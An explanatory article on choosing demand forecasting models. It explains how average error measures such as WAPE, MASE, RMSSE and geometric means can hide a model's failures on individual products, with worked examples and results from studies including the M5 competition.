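# Choosing a demand forecasting model when the average error hides failures on single products

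## What is being compared when demand forecasting models are tested?

Demand forecasting means estimating how many units of a product customers will want over a coming period. Retailers, manufacturers and spare-parts suppliers forecast every product they stock, often separately for each location. A product series is the demand history of one product, or of one product at one location. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) uses, among other data, the daily Walmart sales from the public forecasting competition M5, which cover 3,049 items in ten stores, or 30,490 product series. Nobody can inspect that many forecasts one by one, so software produces them and people choose which forecasting model it runs.

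Each forecast informs a decision about one product. A forecast that is too high leaves a shop with unsold goods and extra storage and labour costs, while one that is too low leads to lost sales and a worse reputation (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2025, *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*). The decision also determines the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast must reach. According to Iyer and Dabbeeru, retailers order stock for each store daily, plan promotions in blocks of six to twelve weeks and agree supplier terms for the year ahead. Spare parts can take months to arrive. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026, *Accuracy Is Not Service*) assume a six-month wait for replenishment, so they score each model on total demand over six months.

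### The candidate models

The simplest candidates need no fitting. A naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and a seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so last December's sales become the forecast for this December. Testers use forecasts like these as baselines, which a model must beat to be worth using. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that the naive forecast is in theory the best one for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. A more complex model can beat it on such a series only by luck.

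Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of demand. After each period, the new estimate is α times the latest demand plus (1 − α) times the old estimate, where α is between 0 and 1. Older demand therefore counts for less. Extended versions also track trend and seasonality.

Exponential smoothing works poorly for a product that sells only now and then, because the estimate jumps after every sale and sinks in between. Croston's method, from 1972, separately smooths the size of each demand and the interval between demands, then divides the size by the interval. If a product sells six units every three months, the forecast is two a month. The later Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) scales the forecast down slightly, because Croston's ratio is too high on average. The Teunter–Syntetos–Babai method (TSB), also later, replaces the interval with a probability of demand and updates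 it every period, so the forecast falls when a product stops selling.

All of these are local models, which are fitted to each product series separately. A global model is one model trained on many product series at once. Gradient-boosted trees are usually trained as global models. They add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's comparison, the inputs to LightGBM, a widely used gradient-boosting program, include past sales, rolling averages, price, the calendar and planned promotions. Global neural models, such as DeepAR, N-HiTS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, fit one network across all the series.

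The newest family is pretrained time series models, which a company can run without training them on its own data. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's current one. It has 330 million parameters, and Google trained it on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. A user supplies a product's sales history and, if there is one, the promotion calendar. The model forecasts the whole horizon in one pass, with nine quantiles for each period to show the uncertainty.

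Serious comparisons now cover most of these families together. Chin and colleagues tested 38 methods on spare parts. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) tests 24 methods and a seasonal naive reference on data from a marketplace for technical field service. Each series in that data is the monthly spending of one business customer rather than the sales of one product.

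### The rolling-origin test

A model's fit to past sales is a poor predictor of how well it will forecast. The textbook chapter *Forecasting competitions* fits four models of increasing complexity to twelve months of one series, then uses each to forecast the next six. Each more complex model fitted the twelve months better but forecast the next six worse, because its extra flexibility fitted noise. Testers therefore hold back the most recent data when fitting models and score the forecasts against it.

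Testing models on a single held-back stretch of data is still unreliable. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model score best. The standard remedy is the rolling-origin test, which repeats the test from successive past dates, called origins. Each origin is the last date whose data the model may use.

The chapter's example has 24 months of data and a horizon of three months. The tester hides everything after month 18, fits each model to months 1 to 18 and records its forecasts for months 19, 20 and 21. The tester then adds month 19 to the history, refits the models and records their forecasts for months 20 to 22. This repeats one month at a time until the fourth and last origin, month 21, which gives forecasts for months 22 to 24. Each model makes twelve forecasts, none of which uses data from the month it predicts.

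The training history can grow with each origin, or it can stay the same length by dropping the oldest month each time a new one is added. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of global models for retail, uses a growing history, partly because some of its series are too short to drop any data from.

Global models and tuned models need more care because information from the future can leak into the test. If a tester trains one model across all products on the full history and then tests it on past dates, the model has already been trained on the demand it is supposed to predict. Islam and Mohammed therefore retrained their five panel-wide models at each of eight forecast origins, three months apart. Inputs can leak future information too. A test that uses the actual weather, when a planner would have had only a weather forecast, makes every model that uses weather look more accurate than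 it would be in practice.

Test data can also leak into a model through tuning. Most models have settings that somebody must choose, and choosing them by their score on the test data makes the test part of the training. Testers therefore split the history into three consecutive parts: training data to fit the model, validation data to choose its settings, and test data to score the result. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) is a clear example, though it covers electricity rather than products. Its test period is 359 days, the 180 days before that are used only for tuning, and everything earlier is training data. Within the test period, each model makes 30-day forecasts for 38 houses from 48 origins a week apart, which gives 54,720 daily forecasts per model.

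Iyer and Dabbeeru's results suggest that the third part matters a great deal. They searched for better LightGBM settings on nine retail data sets and set aside one later window that they did not use for any decision. The chosen settings improved the score on the search windows for all nine data sets, but did worse than the starting settings on the later window for five. Across all the candidate settings they ran in full, improvement on the search windows had a correlation of only 0.05 with improvement on the later window.

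### Four ways to measure the error

The test leaves a pile of forecasts with the demand that followed, and an error measure reduces the pile for one product and one model to a single number. Write $y_t$ for demand in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast. The training history runs from period 1 to period $T$, and the forecast covers the next $H$ periods. The mean absolute error (MAE) is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|$$

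It comes in units of the product, which makes it useless for comparing products: an MAE of 15 is excellent if monthly demand is about 2,000 and poor if it is 30. WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, divides the sum of absolute errors by the sum of demand:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} y_t}$$

The other two measures divide by the error of a naive forecast on the same series. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, uses absolute errors, and RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, uses squared ones, so that a single large miss weighs more than several small ones:

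$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 \text{ over the } H \text{ forecast periods}}{\text{mean of } (y_t - y_{t-1})^2 \text{ over the training history}}}$$

Suppose a product sold 7, 11, 9, 13 and 11 units in five months of training history. Sales changed by 4, 2, 4 and 2 units from month to month, so the denominator of MASE is 3, and the mean squared change, used in RMSSE, is 10. A model forecasts 10 units for each of the next three months, and customers buy 12, 7 and 11. The absolute errors are 2, 3 and 1. The naive forecast would have been 11 each month, with errors of 1, 4 and 0.

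| Forecast | MAE | WAPE | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (10 each month) | 2.00 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Naive (11 each month) | 1.67 | 17% | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The model's MASE is well below 1, yet the naive forecast was closer on average over the same three months. This can happen because the denominator of MASE comes from the training history, and the three test months happened to be easier. Competitive methods can also have a MASE above 1. The textbook chapter *Error measures* cites values of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data, which are high largely because forecasting many periods ahead is harder than making the one-step forecasts in the denominator. To find out whether a model fails on a product, we therefore have to compare it with the baseline over the same test periods. In what follows, a failure is a product on which the chosen model's error is larger than the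 baseline's. The result can still depend on the error measure. By RMSSE, the model in the example beats the naive forecast, because the naive forecast's one miss of four units counts heavily once squared.

Scores from different studies are seldom comparable, even when they have the same name. To calculate MASE, Islam and Mohammed divide a model's error by the error of a seasonal naive forecast. Chin and colleagues divide the model's error over six months by the error of a three-month average over the same six months, and leave the model's error unscaled where that average has no error.

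### The table of errors

Svetunkov stores the results of a rolling-origin test by series, model, origin and number of steps ahead. Summarise over the last two and what remains is a table with one row per product and one column per model. Here is a tiny invented one, with MASE in the cells:

| Product | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
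| Umbrellas | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Brake cables | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

Companies usually average each column of a table like this and adopt the model with the lowest average for every product, which is called aggregate selection. Here the trees have the lowest average, 0.88, although they do worse than the baseline on brake cables. Individual selection chooses a model separately for each product. The lowest error in a product's row belongs to the hindsight best, the model that turned out most accurate for that product. Regret is the difference between that error and the chosen model's error. A real table has thousands of rows, and its cells are estimates from a handful of origins, so some of the differences within a row are noise.

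In practice, tables of results also have missing entries. Four of Islam and Mohammed's methods needed more history than some customers had, so they could be scored on only 10,341 of the 11,516 combinations of customer and origin. Some forecasting software fills such gaps with a baseline forecast without reporting it, which makes a method look more widely usable than it is. Chin and colleagues instead log and count every failed run.

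### Four classes of demand

Forecasters often group product series by their pattern of demand. The usual scheme, which the review *Forecasting* (2020) traces to Syntetos and colleagues in 2005, uses two numbers for each series. The average demand interval (ADI) is the average number of periods from one demand to the next. The squared coefficient of variation (CV²) is the variance of the nonzero demand sizes divided by the square of their mean.

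| | CV² below 0.49 | CV² of 0.49 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADI below 1.32 | Smooth | Erratic |
| ADI of 1.32 or more | Intermittent | Lumpy |

Two products that each sell eight units a year, in four separate months, both have an ADI of about 3. Demand is intermittent if the four sales are 2, 2, 3 and 1 units (CV² = 0.125), but lumpy if they are 1, 1, 1 and 5 (CV² = 0.75). The class also depends on the length of the period, because combining daily sales into monthly totals removes many of the zeros. It can also change over time, so Islam and Mohammed recompute it at every forecast origin from the training data alone.

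Most forecasting methods work best on smooth demand, which can be rare. Hobor and colleagues classified about 75,000 daily product-and-store series from a large retailer in South-East Europe and found that 70% were intermittent, 23% lumpy, 3% erratic and 2% smooth. Most of the rest had no demand. In the monthly spare-parts data of Chin and colleagues, 90% of the series were intermittent or lumpy.

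For such products, three of the four error measures have a serious flaw because they can favour a forecast of zero. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median of demand, which is zero when more than half the periods have no sales. *Error measures* illustrates this with simulated products that sell 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period on average. For all three, always forecasting zero gives the best expected MAE, but a planner who followed that forecast would stock nothing. WAPE and MASE have the same flaw, because for any one product they are the MAE divided by a number that does not depend on the forecast. RMSSE does not favour the zero forecast in this way, because expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean.

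## Why can the model with the best average fail on many products?

A table of errors with thousands of rows is hard to use. Sun, Feng and colleagues (*DFSeer*, 2020) interviewed four specialists at a manufacturing company, two who build forecasting models and two who choose among them. The company's tables listed the accuracy of every model on every product. The specialists complained that they had to scroll through pages of numbers and still could not tell whether the model they picked would forecast well.

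An average reduces a model's errors to one number, so a good average can hide bad forecasts for many products. The organisers of the M5 forecasting competition ranked entries by a revenue-weighted average of errors over twelve levels of aggregation, from total sales down to one product in one store. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, reports that the winning entry had a lower squared error than simple exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. The runner-up did better than smoothing on 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to its forecasts all being whole numbers.

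### Five products and two models

Suppose a shop tests two models and a baseline on five products. The table shows each product's mean monthly demand and the MAE of each forecast, in units. The last two columns show each model's MAE divided by the baseline's, so a model fails on a product when its ratio is above 1.

| Product | Mean demand | MAE of A | MAE of B | MAE of baseline | A ÷ baseline | B ÷ baseline |
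|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 130 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Bread | 400 | 40 | 48 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Honey | 50 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Candles | 40 | 28 | 14 | 20 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Corkscrews | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 1,500 | 187 | 201 | 240 | | |

Model A has a WAPE of 187/1,500, or 12.5%, against 13.4% for B and 16.0% for the baseline. A shop that uses aggregate selection therefore adopts A, even though A fails on honey, candles and corkscrews and B fails on no product.

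Using A for milk and bread and B for the other three products would cut the sum of errors to 153 units, a WAPE of 10.2%. A's regret is its error above that total, 34 units a month, all of it on the three products that make up 7% of demand. Because the 10.2% relies on hindsight, it is the lowest WAPE that choosing between these two models for each product could achieve.

### Errors cancel in a total

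WAPE adds up the absolute values of the products' errors. If a company compares models on total sales instead, an over-forecast on one product can cancel an under-forecast on another. Suppose that in one month model A misses every product by exactly its MAE for that product, too high on milk and corkscrews and too low on the other three. The errors are +80, −40, −30, −28 and +9. The forecast of total sales is only 9 units (0.6%) too low, although the absolute errors on the five products add up to 187 units.

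Errors on single products cancel more in the total as the number of products grows. If $n$ products sell similar amounts and their errors are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the total has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Total demand grows in proportion to $n$, so the relative error of the total shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, although any error that all products share does not shrink.

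Comparing models on total demand can favor the worse model for single products. For example, one model might miss each of 100 equal-sized products by about 20%, at random in either direction, while another over-forecasts every product by 5%. The first model's errors partly cancel in the total, so its typical error there is 2%, compared with 5% for the second. The comparison would therefore favor the first model, even though its typical error on a single product is four times as large.

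Ups and downs in demand also cancel when added together, which makes a total easier to forecast than its parts. In Islam and Mohammed's marketplace data, the market total moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Almost any method can fit a series that smooth, so comparing methods on the total does little to separate good ones from bad ones. The methods rank very differently on single customers, and weighting customers by volume removes little of that difference, so cancellation mattered more than the weights in this data.

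### Large sellers dominate a pooled error

Even without cancellation, a pooled error depends mostly on the products that sell most. WAPE is a weighted average of the WAPEs of the individual products, and each weight is the product's share of demand. Model A's WAPEs on the five products, from milk to corkscrews, are 8%, 10%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Milk has a weight of 67% and corkscrews 0.7%, so A's error of 90% on corkscrews adds only 0.6 points to its overall WAPE. A's lead over B is 14 units, so its MAE on corkscrews could rise from 9 to 22, more than twice the mean demand for them, and the shop would still prefer A.

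Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse. If both models missed by their MAE on each product every month, B's sum of squared errors would be 76% larger than A's, although its sum of absolute errors is only 7% larger. *Forecasting and loss functions* found this effect in an early forecasting competition, and traces good performance by mean squared error to a small number of the 1,001 series.

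The same imbalance can arise while a global model is learning, before anyone compares models. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the retailer JD.com, points out that training adjusts a model in proportion to its errors across all products. Slow sellers have small errors in units, so they have little influence on what the model learns. They also tend to have the most irregular demand. A global model can therefore learn little about the same products that barely count in a volume-weighted test.

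### Extreme ratios dominate an arithmetic mean

Dividing each error by the baseline's error gives every product the same weight. In the five-product example, this reverses the ranking, because the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.14 for A and 0.76 for B.

Averaging ratios can also mislead, because a tiny denominator produces a huge ratio. Suppose a model's error is 0.8 times the baseline's on 99 of 100 products. On the last product, sales barely change, so the baseline is almost perfect and the model's ratio is 30. The model's mean ratio is 1.09, which is worse than the 1.05 of a rival that is 5% worse than the baseline on every product.

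Real tests produce ratios like this. Chin and colleagues compared models on a public spare-parts data set in which 90% of the months have no demand. The pretrained model Moirai had a mean ratio of 14.2, while the best methods were close to 1. Some of that excess may come from parts where the baseline made no errors, because Moirai's errors on those parts were left unscaled. On the researchers' own industrial data, the best method depended on how they averaged the errors. A weighted moving average had the lowest mean ratio, but pretrained models did best when the researchers divided the sum of all errors by the sum of the baseline's errors. The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of parts.

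### The case for the geometric mean

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that the arithmetic mean is the wrong way to average ratios even when none of them is extreme. Suppose a model halves the baseline's error on one product and doubles it on another. The ratios of the model's error to the baseline's are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than the baseline. If we instead divide the baseline's errors by the model's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the baseline looks 25% worse than the model, which contradicts the first result.

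They also show that MASE, averaged over many products, is an arithmetic mean of such ratios and has the same bias towards the baseline. They recommend the geometric mean instead. If $r_i$ is the model's MAE on product $i$ divided by the baseline's, and $n_i$ is the number of forecasts tested on that product, then for $m$ products

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i}$$

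With the geometric mean, halving and doubling cancel exactly, since √(0.5 × 2) = 1. If each of the five products has the same number of forecasts, a model's score is the fifth root of its five ratios multiplied together, which is 1.04 for A and 0.76 for B. In the 100-product example, the model with the single ratio of 30 scores 0.83 and easily beats its rival. The choice of baseline also no longer affects the ranking. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators, so changing the baseline multiplies every model's score by the same number.

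Davydenko and Fildes tested the measure on 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods, to see whether the company's staff had improved 4,779 statistical forecasts by adjusting them by hand. The mean percentage error, with the most extreme 2% trimmed, rose from 34.5% to 37.2%, which suggests that the adjustments did harm. But the median percentage error fell from 25% to 20%, and the adjustments cut the error by 10% as measured by the geometric mean of relative MAEs.

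Recent benchmarks have largely adopted this kind of average. *fev-bench* (2025) ranks models by the geometric mean of their errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, and limits how large or small any one ratio can be. *EnergyBench* (2026), which covers European power markets, also uses the geometric mean for its main results. The error must be above zero on every product, because a single zero would make the whole average zero. *This Time is Different* (2025) therefore uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. If the naive forecast makes no error on a series, the paper scores that series separately, without any division.

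The geometric mean still hides failures. A's score of 1.04 suggests that it is about as good as the baseline on every product, but its ratios run from 0.62 to 1.80. A third model with ratios of 0.4 on three products and 1.5 on two would score 0.68 and beat B, despite failing on two products out of five. The arithmetic mean would put B first, with 0.76 against 0.84. Davydenko and Fildes regard the arithmetic mean as biased towards the baseline, but that bias is a reasonable penalty for a company that fears failures more than it values improvements.

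Model A beats the baseline on two products and model B on five, so counting these wins would show A's weakness immediately. But a count gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. For this reason, Hyndman and Koehler, who proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, left such counts out of their comparison of measures.

### Different models win in different groups

Model A does well on large sellers and badly on small ones. A model can also do well on products with one pattern of demand and badly on products with another, so its average error depends on how many products of each kind the test contains.

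Suppose one model's error is 0.7 times the baseline's on smooth products and 1.3 times on intermittent ones, while a rival's is 0.9 times on both. If a share $w$ of the products is intermittent, the first model's mean ratio is

$$0.7(1-w) + 1.3w = 0.7 + 0.6w$$

The first model's mean ratio is below the second's 0.90 whenever fewer than a third of the products are intermittent. At 30%, the first model has the lower mean ratio, 0.88, but fails on every intermittent product. If it did equally badly on lumpy products, its mean ratio would be 1.26 at the South-East European retailer that Hobor and colleagues studied, where 93% of the series are intermittent or lumpy. The ranking of the same two models therefore depends on the mix of products. Chin and colleagues report that smooth series dominate the main public data sets, which is a reason for caution with published rankings.

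Nie and colleagues give one reason why such groups exist. They trained models with 13 different loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, on two collections with more than 60,000 series in total. For products with sparse demand, models trained on squared error forecast too much, and models trained on absolute error forecast too little. Using a bigger model did not remove these biases. Their analysis of simulated demand shows that some of the bias would remain even if a model learned every pattern over time perfectly, because that part comes from the loss function itself.

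Chin and colleagues divided their spare parts into 31 segments by demand pattern and ranked the methods separately in each. No class of model was best in all 31. The average ranks of the top 20 methods across the segments were also too close for the statistical test to separate them.

### Each measure rewards a different forecast

Future demand is uncertain, so a single-number forecast has to summarise a range of possible outcomes. Kolassa argues in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) that each error measure rewards a different summary, such as the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Two models can therefore assign the same probabilities to future demand but report different numbers, and their ranking can change when the tester changes the measure.

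The difference is greatest for products that often sell nothing. Say demand is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so the mean is 4. Forecasting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Forecasting the mean gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. For any forecast $f$ between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error is

$$0.6f + 0.4(10 - f) = 4 + 0.2f$$

A forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE, although the product sells four units a month on average, because every extra unit in the forecast raises the expected absolute error by 0.2. The expected squared error is 24 for a forecast of the mean and 40 for zero, so the mean is better by that measure. If the zero forecast were the baseline, a forecast of the true mean would fail by MAE and clearly succeed by squared error.

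Less extreme products show the same effect. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example in which demand follows a skewed distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast is 2 by squared error, 1.678 by MAE and only 0.693 by MAPE. MAPE favors the low forecast because it averages each error as a percentage of that period's demand, and a forecast that is too high when demand is low produces a huge percentage.

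These shortfalls add up when the forecasts are summed. Two such products have a combined mean of 4, but their MAE-optimal forecasts add up to 3.356. If their demands are independent, the forecast of their total with the lowest expected MAE is 3.672. Even a company that used MAE at both levels would therefore have to accept product forecasts that don't add up to the total forecast, or use worse forecasts on at least one level. Across a warehouse of slow sellers, models chosen for low MAE can leave total stock well short of demand.

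Gneiting, in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), concludes that averaging errors can lead to badly wrong conclusions unless the error measure matches the forecasting task. The remedy is to tell forecasters in advance which measure will be used to judge their forecasts, or which summary of demand to report. There is some evidence that the choice of measure matters less in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared common measures in a large empirical study and found only small differences in the average ranking of methods. But an average ranking combines many series, so two measures can produce the same one and still rank the methods differently for a particular slow seller.

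### When an average is a good guide

The best argument for averages is that they are stable. A handful of test origins is weak evidence about one product. If chance alone moves each product's ratio by about 0.3 and the products are independent, it moves the mean over 1,000 products by only about 0.01. Real products share the same months and shocks, so averaging adds less stability than this, but the gain can still be large. Islam and Mohammed redrew their customers at random 2,000 times, and the company's own method kept the same rank among 25 in 1,992 of the draws. They also averaged the differences in error within each calendar month, to allow for shocks that hit many customers at once, and every method that had significantly beaten the company's method still did.

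Weighting by volume reduces this stability. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of items in a weighted average is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the five products, this is 1.9, so if their percentage errors were equally noisy, WAPE would be about as unstable as a plain average over two products.

The second argument is that weighting products by volume may reflect the money at stake. A 10% error on milk leaves the shop with 100 unsold cartons or 100 disappointed customers, while a 10% error on corkscrews is an error of one corkscrew. If a unit of error costs about the same on every product, the model with the lower total error costs the shop less, and the shop should prefer A to B despite A's three failures. *EnergyBench* gives every series equal weight, and acknowledges that its results therefore do not show where most energy is at stake.

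That argument depends on the cost per unit, and demand is a poor stand-in for cost when prices differ. *Error measures* suggests weighting by a product's cost or margin. B would be the cheaper model if a one-unit error on corkscrews cost more than 3.8 times as much as a one-unit error on any other product. Weighting by volume can be even more misleading when products depend on each other. In the spare-parts contract that Chin and colleagues studied, one missing part makes the whole order count as a failure.

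An average is also enough when one model is best nearly everywhere. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, note that choosing a method separately for each series cannot help if one method dominates, and helps little if the candidates produce similar forecasts. Some decisions depend only on a total. A manager hiring warehouse staff needs the total volume to be right, so errors that cancel between products do no harm.

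When a model is used to replenish single products, a low average error can hide harm that has little to do with sales volume. Kolassa observes that even a few very bad forecasts among many good ones can destroy users' trust in the whole system. Users then start changing its forecasts by hand or making their own, even for products that the model forecasts well.

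## How much do model rankings change between totals and single products?

Islam and Mohammed, who work for the field-service marketplace Field Nation, measured the change in rankings most directly. They kept the data and forecasting methods the same and changed only how they scored the forecasts. The data cover 67 months, from January 2021 to July 2026.

The customers' monthly spending behaves much like product demand, although it is measured in dollars rather than units and nobody has to hold stock to meet it. Customers pay no subscription, so their spending rises and falls with their projects. Many of the series are short and irregular, and a few large accounts dominate the total.

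### Second on the total, 23rd per customer

The company's own method takes a customer's spending in the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth or decline, so it is only slightly more than a seasonal naive baseline. It was ranked against classical statistical methods, methods for intermittent demand, gradient-boosted trees, two global neural models, six pretrained models and the plain seasonal naive forecast, making 25 forecasts in all.

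The company requires at least 13 months of trading to forecast a customer, and 1,887 of the marketplace's 5,779 customers met that condition on at least one of the eight test dates. The methods forecast the six months after each date. The company's method ranked 23rd of 25 by average RMSSE, with a score of 1.09. The global neural model DeepAR ranked first with 0.81. Nineteen methods beat the company's by a statistically significant margin.

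The same method ranked second of 19 on the market total, and no method was significantly better. A manager who saw only that ranking would have had no reason to replace the method.

Unlike the per-customer test, the test on the total used 22 dates, ranked methods by WAPE and left out six of them, mostly global models that need many series to learn from. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated both tests with the same 19 methods and eight dates. The company's method was again second on the total, and 17th of 19 per customer. Ranking the total by RMSSE instead of WAPE moved it to first. When they weighted each customer by average monthly spending, its per-customer rank rose only from 23rd to 20th of 25. It ranked 23rd of 24 when they extended the horizon to twelve months.

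### Why the ranking reverses

A method can forecast a total well and its parts badly. Suppose 100 customers each spend an average of $100 a month. They share a seasonal pattern that typically moves each customer's spending by $10. Each customer's spending also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of $30.

Repeating last year's value gets the season right but copies last year's random swing, so the forecast error contains two random swings. Forecasting the long-run average avoids the old swing but misses the season. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random swings and $s$ is the typical seasonal movement, the expected squared errors are

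$$\text{last year's value: } 2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{long-run average: } \sigma^2 + s^2$$

Last year's value is therefore the better forecast only when $\sigma$ is smaller than $s$. For one customer, $\sigma$ is 30 and $s$ is 10, so last year's value is worse. For the total, it is better, because the random swings largely cancel, leaving 3% of spending, while the shared season remains at 10%. The table gives the typical error (the root of the expected squared error) as a percentage of average spending.

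| Forecast | One customer | Total of 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's value | 42% | 4.2% |
| Long-run average | 32% | 10.4% |
| True seasonal pattern | 30% | 3.0% |

The long-run average is better for every customer, yet its error on the total is more than twice as large.

### Splitting the total step by step

To find where the ranking changes between the total and single customers, Islam and Mohammed sorted all 5,779 customers by size, divided them into ever smaller groups, and ranked the same 19 methods on each group's combined spending.

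| Groups | Customers per group | Rank of company's method by median WAPE | Rank by average RMSSE | Share of groups' series that are smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 27% |

The rank never improves as the groups get smaller, and most of the fall comes at the first split, when each group still has more than a thousand customers. Sorting customers by size explains part of that drop, because it leaves some groups with no large accounts. When the researchers assigned customers to groups at random, the ranks by WAPE fell more gradually, from 2 to 6, 10, 15 and 16. A company that tests its models on product categories may therefore get a ranking that differs from both the one on total sales and the one on single products.

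The first row also shows how uncertain a rank on a single total is. The company's method ranks fifth by RMSSE here, although it ranked first in the earlier check, which used fewer dates.

### Different winners in different demand classes

Splitting the customers by demand class changes the winner too.

| Demand class | Forecasts scored (customer and date) | Best method | Its RMSSE | Rank of company's method, of 25 |
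|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4,074 | N-HiTS | 0.803 | 22 |
| Erratic | 4,295 | DeepAR | 0.700 | 23 |
| Intermittent | 579 | IMAPA | 1.199 | 24 |
| Lumpy | 2,568 | DeepAR | 0.870 | 24 |

DeepAR has the lowest average error overall but leads in only two classes. Its loss to N-HiTS on smooth customers matters little, since both are global neural models and their overall scores are almost equal (0.806 and 0.809). Its loss on intermittent customers matters more, because neither neural model makes the top three there. IMAPA ranks first in that class. It is a method for intermittent demand that groups the history into periods of several lengths and averages the resulting forecasts. Intermittent customers account for only 5% of the scored forecasts, so they hardly affect the overall ranking.

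The company's own method is near the bottom in every class, so the mix of customers cannot explain its poor rank.

### The same test on shop sales and tourism

Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on the public M5 data, which do record product demand. They added up Walmart's daily unit sales by month and compared seven simple methods, one of them built like the company's own. That method ranked first on total sales, the three state totals and the ten store totals, fourth on product categories and departments within stores, and last on the 30,490 series for one item in one store. The ranks on total sales and single items were the same with MASE as with RMSSE.

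When five pretrained models were added, one of them, FlowState, replaced the previous winner on the total. The company-style method ranked second of twelve on the total but still last per item and store. The best method for single items was a damped form of simple smoothing, narrowly ahead of two pretrained models. Because the M5 data are public, developers may have trained some of the pretrained models on them, which would make those models look better than they are. That cannot explain why the company-style method came last, because it was already less accurate than all six simple methods before the pretrained models were added.

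The reversal was weaker on Australian tourism data, which record monthly visitor nights in 304 series by region and purpose of travel. The company-style method again ranked first of seven on the national total and last on the single series. But only one of the six other methods beat it significantly on the single series, compared with all six on M5. The smaller number of series was not the main reason. When the researchers drew random samples of 304 series from M5, the method ranked last in every sample, and between three and six other methods beat it significantly.

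We would expect this weaker result because the tourism series are smooth and strongly seasonal, so last year's value carries little noise into the forecast and there is less to cancel in the totals. If the random swings in the invented example were $11 instead of $30, last year's value would do only slightly worse than the long-run average for one customer, with a typical error of 15.6% compared with 14.9%.

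### The M5 competition's own results

The M5 competition itself seems to contradict all this, because its best entries gained most on totals and least on single products. Part of the explanation is the way the organisers scored it. Teams forecast daily sales of every item in every store for 28 days, and the organisers added these forecasts up to get the eleven higher levels. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, define the score as a weighted sum of the RMSSE of all 42,840 series:

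$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \cdot \text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12} \cdot \frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

The weights are based on sales in the 28 days before the forecast. Each of the twelve levels counts equally, so the single series of total sales has as much weight as all 30,490 item-and-store series together. The nine levels above single products contain only 154 series but carry 75% of the weight.

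The table compares the winner, a combination of LightGBM models, with three of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. Exponential smoothing was the best of the 24. The organisers fitted it to each item in each store and added up the forecasts.

| Level | Series | Seasonal naive | Croston's method | Exponential smoothing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.560 | 0.900 | 0.426 | 0.199 |
| Store | 10 | 0.718 | 0.923 | 0.580 | 0.400 |
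| Department in a store | 70 | 0.888 | 0.983 | 0.728 | 0.573 |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.223 | 1.083 | 1.012 | 0.966 |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 1.176 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
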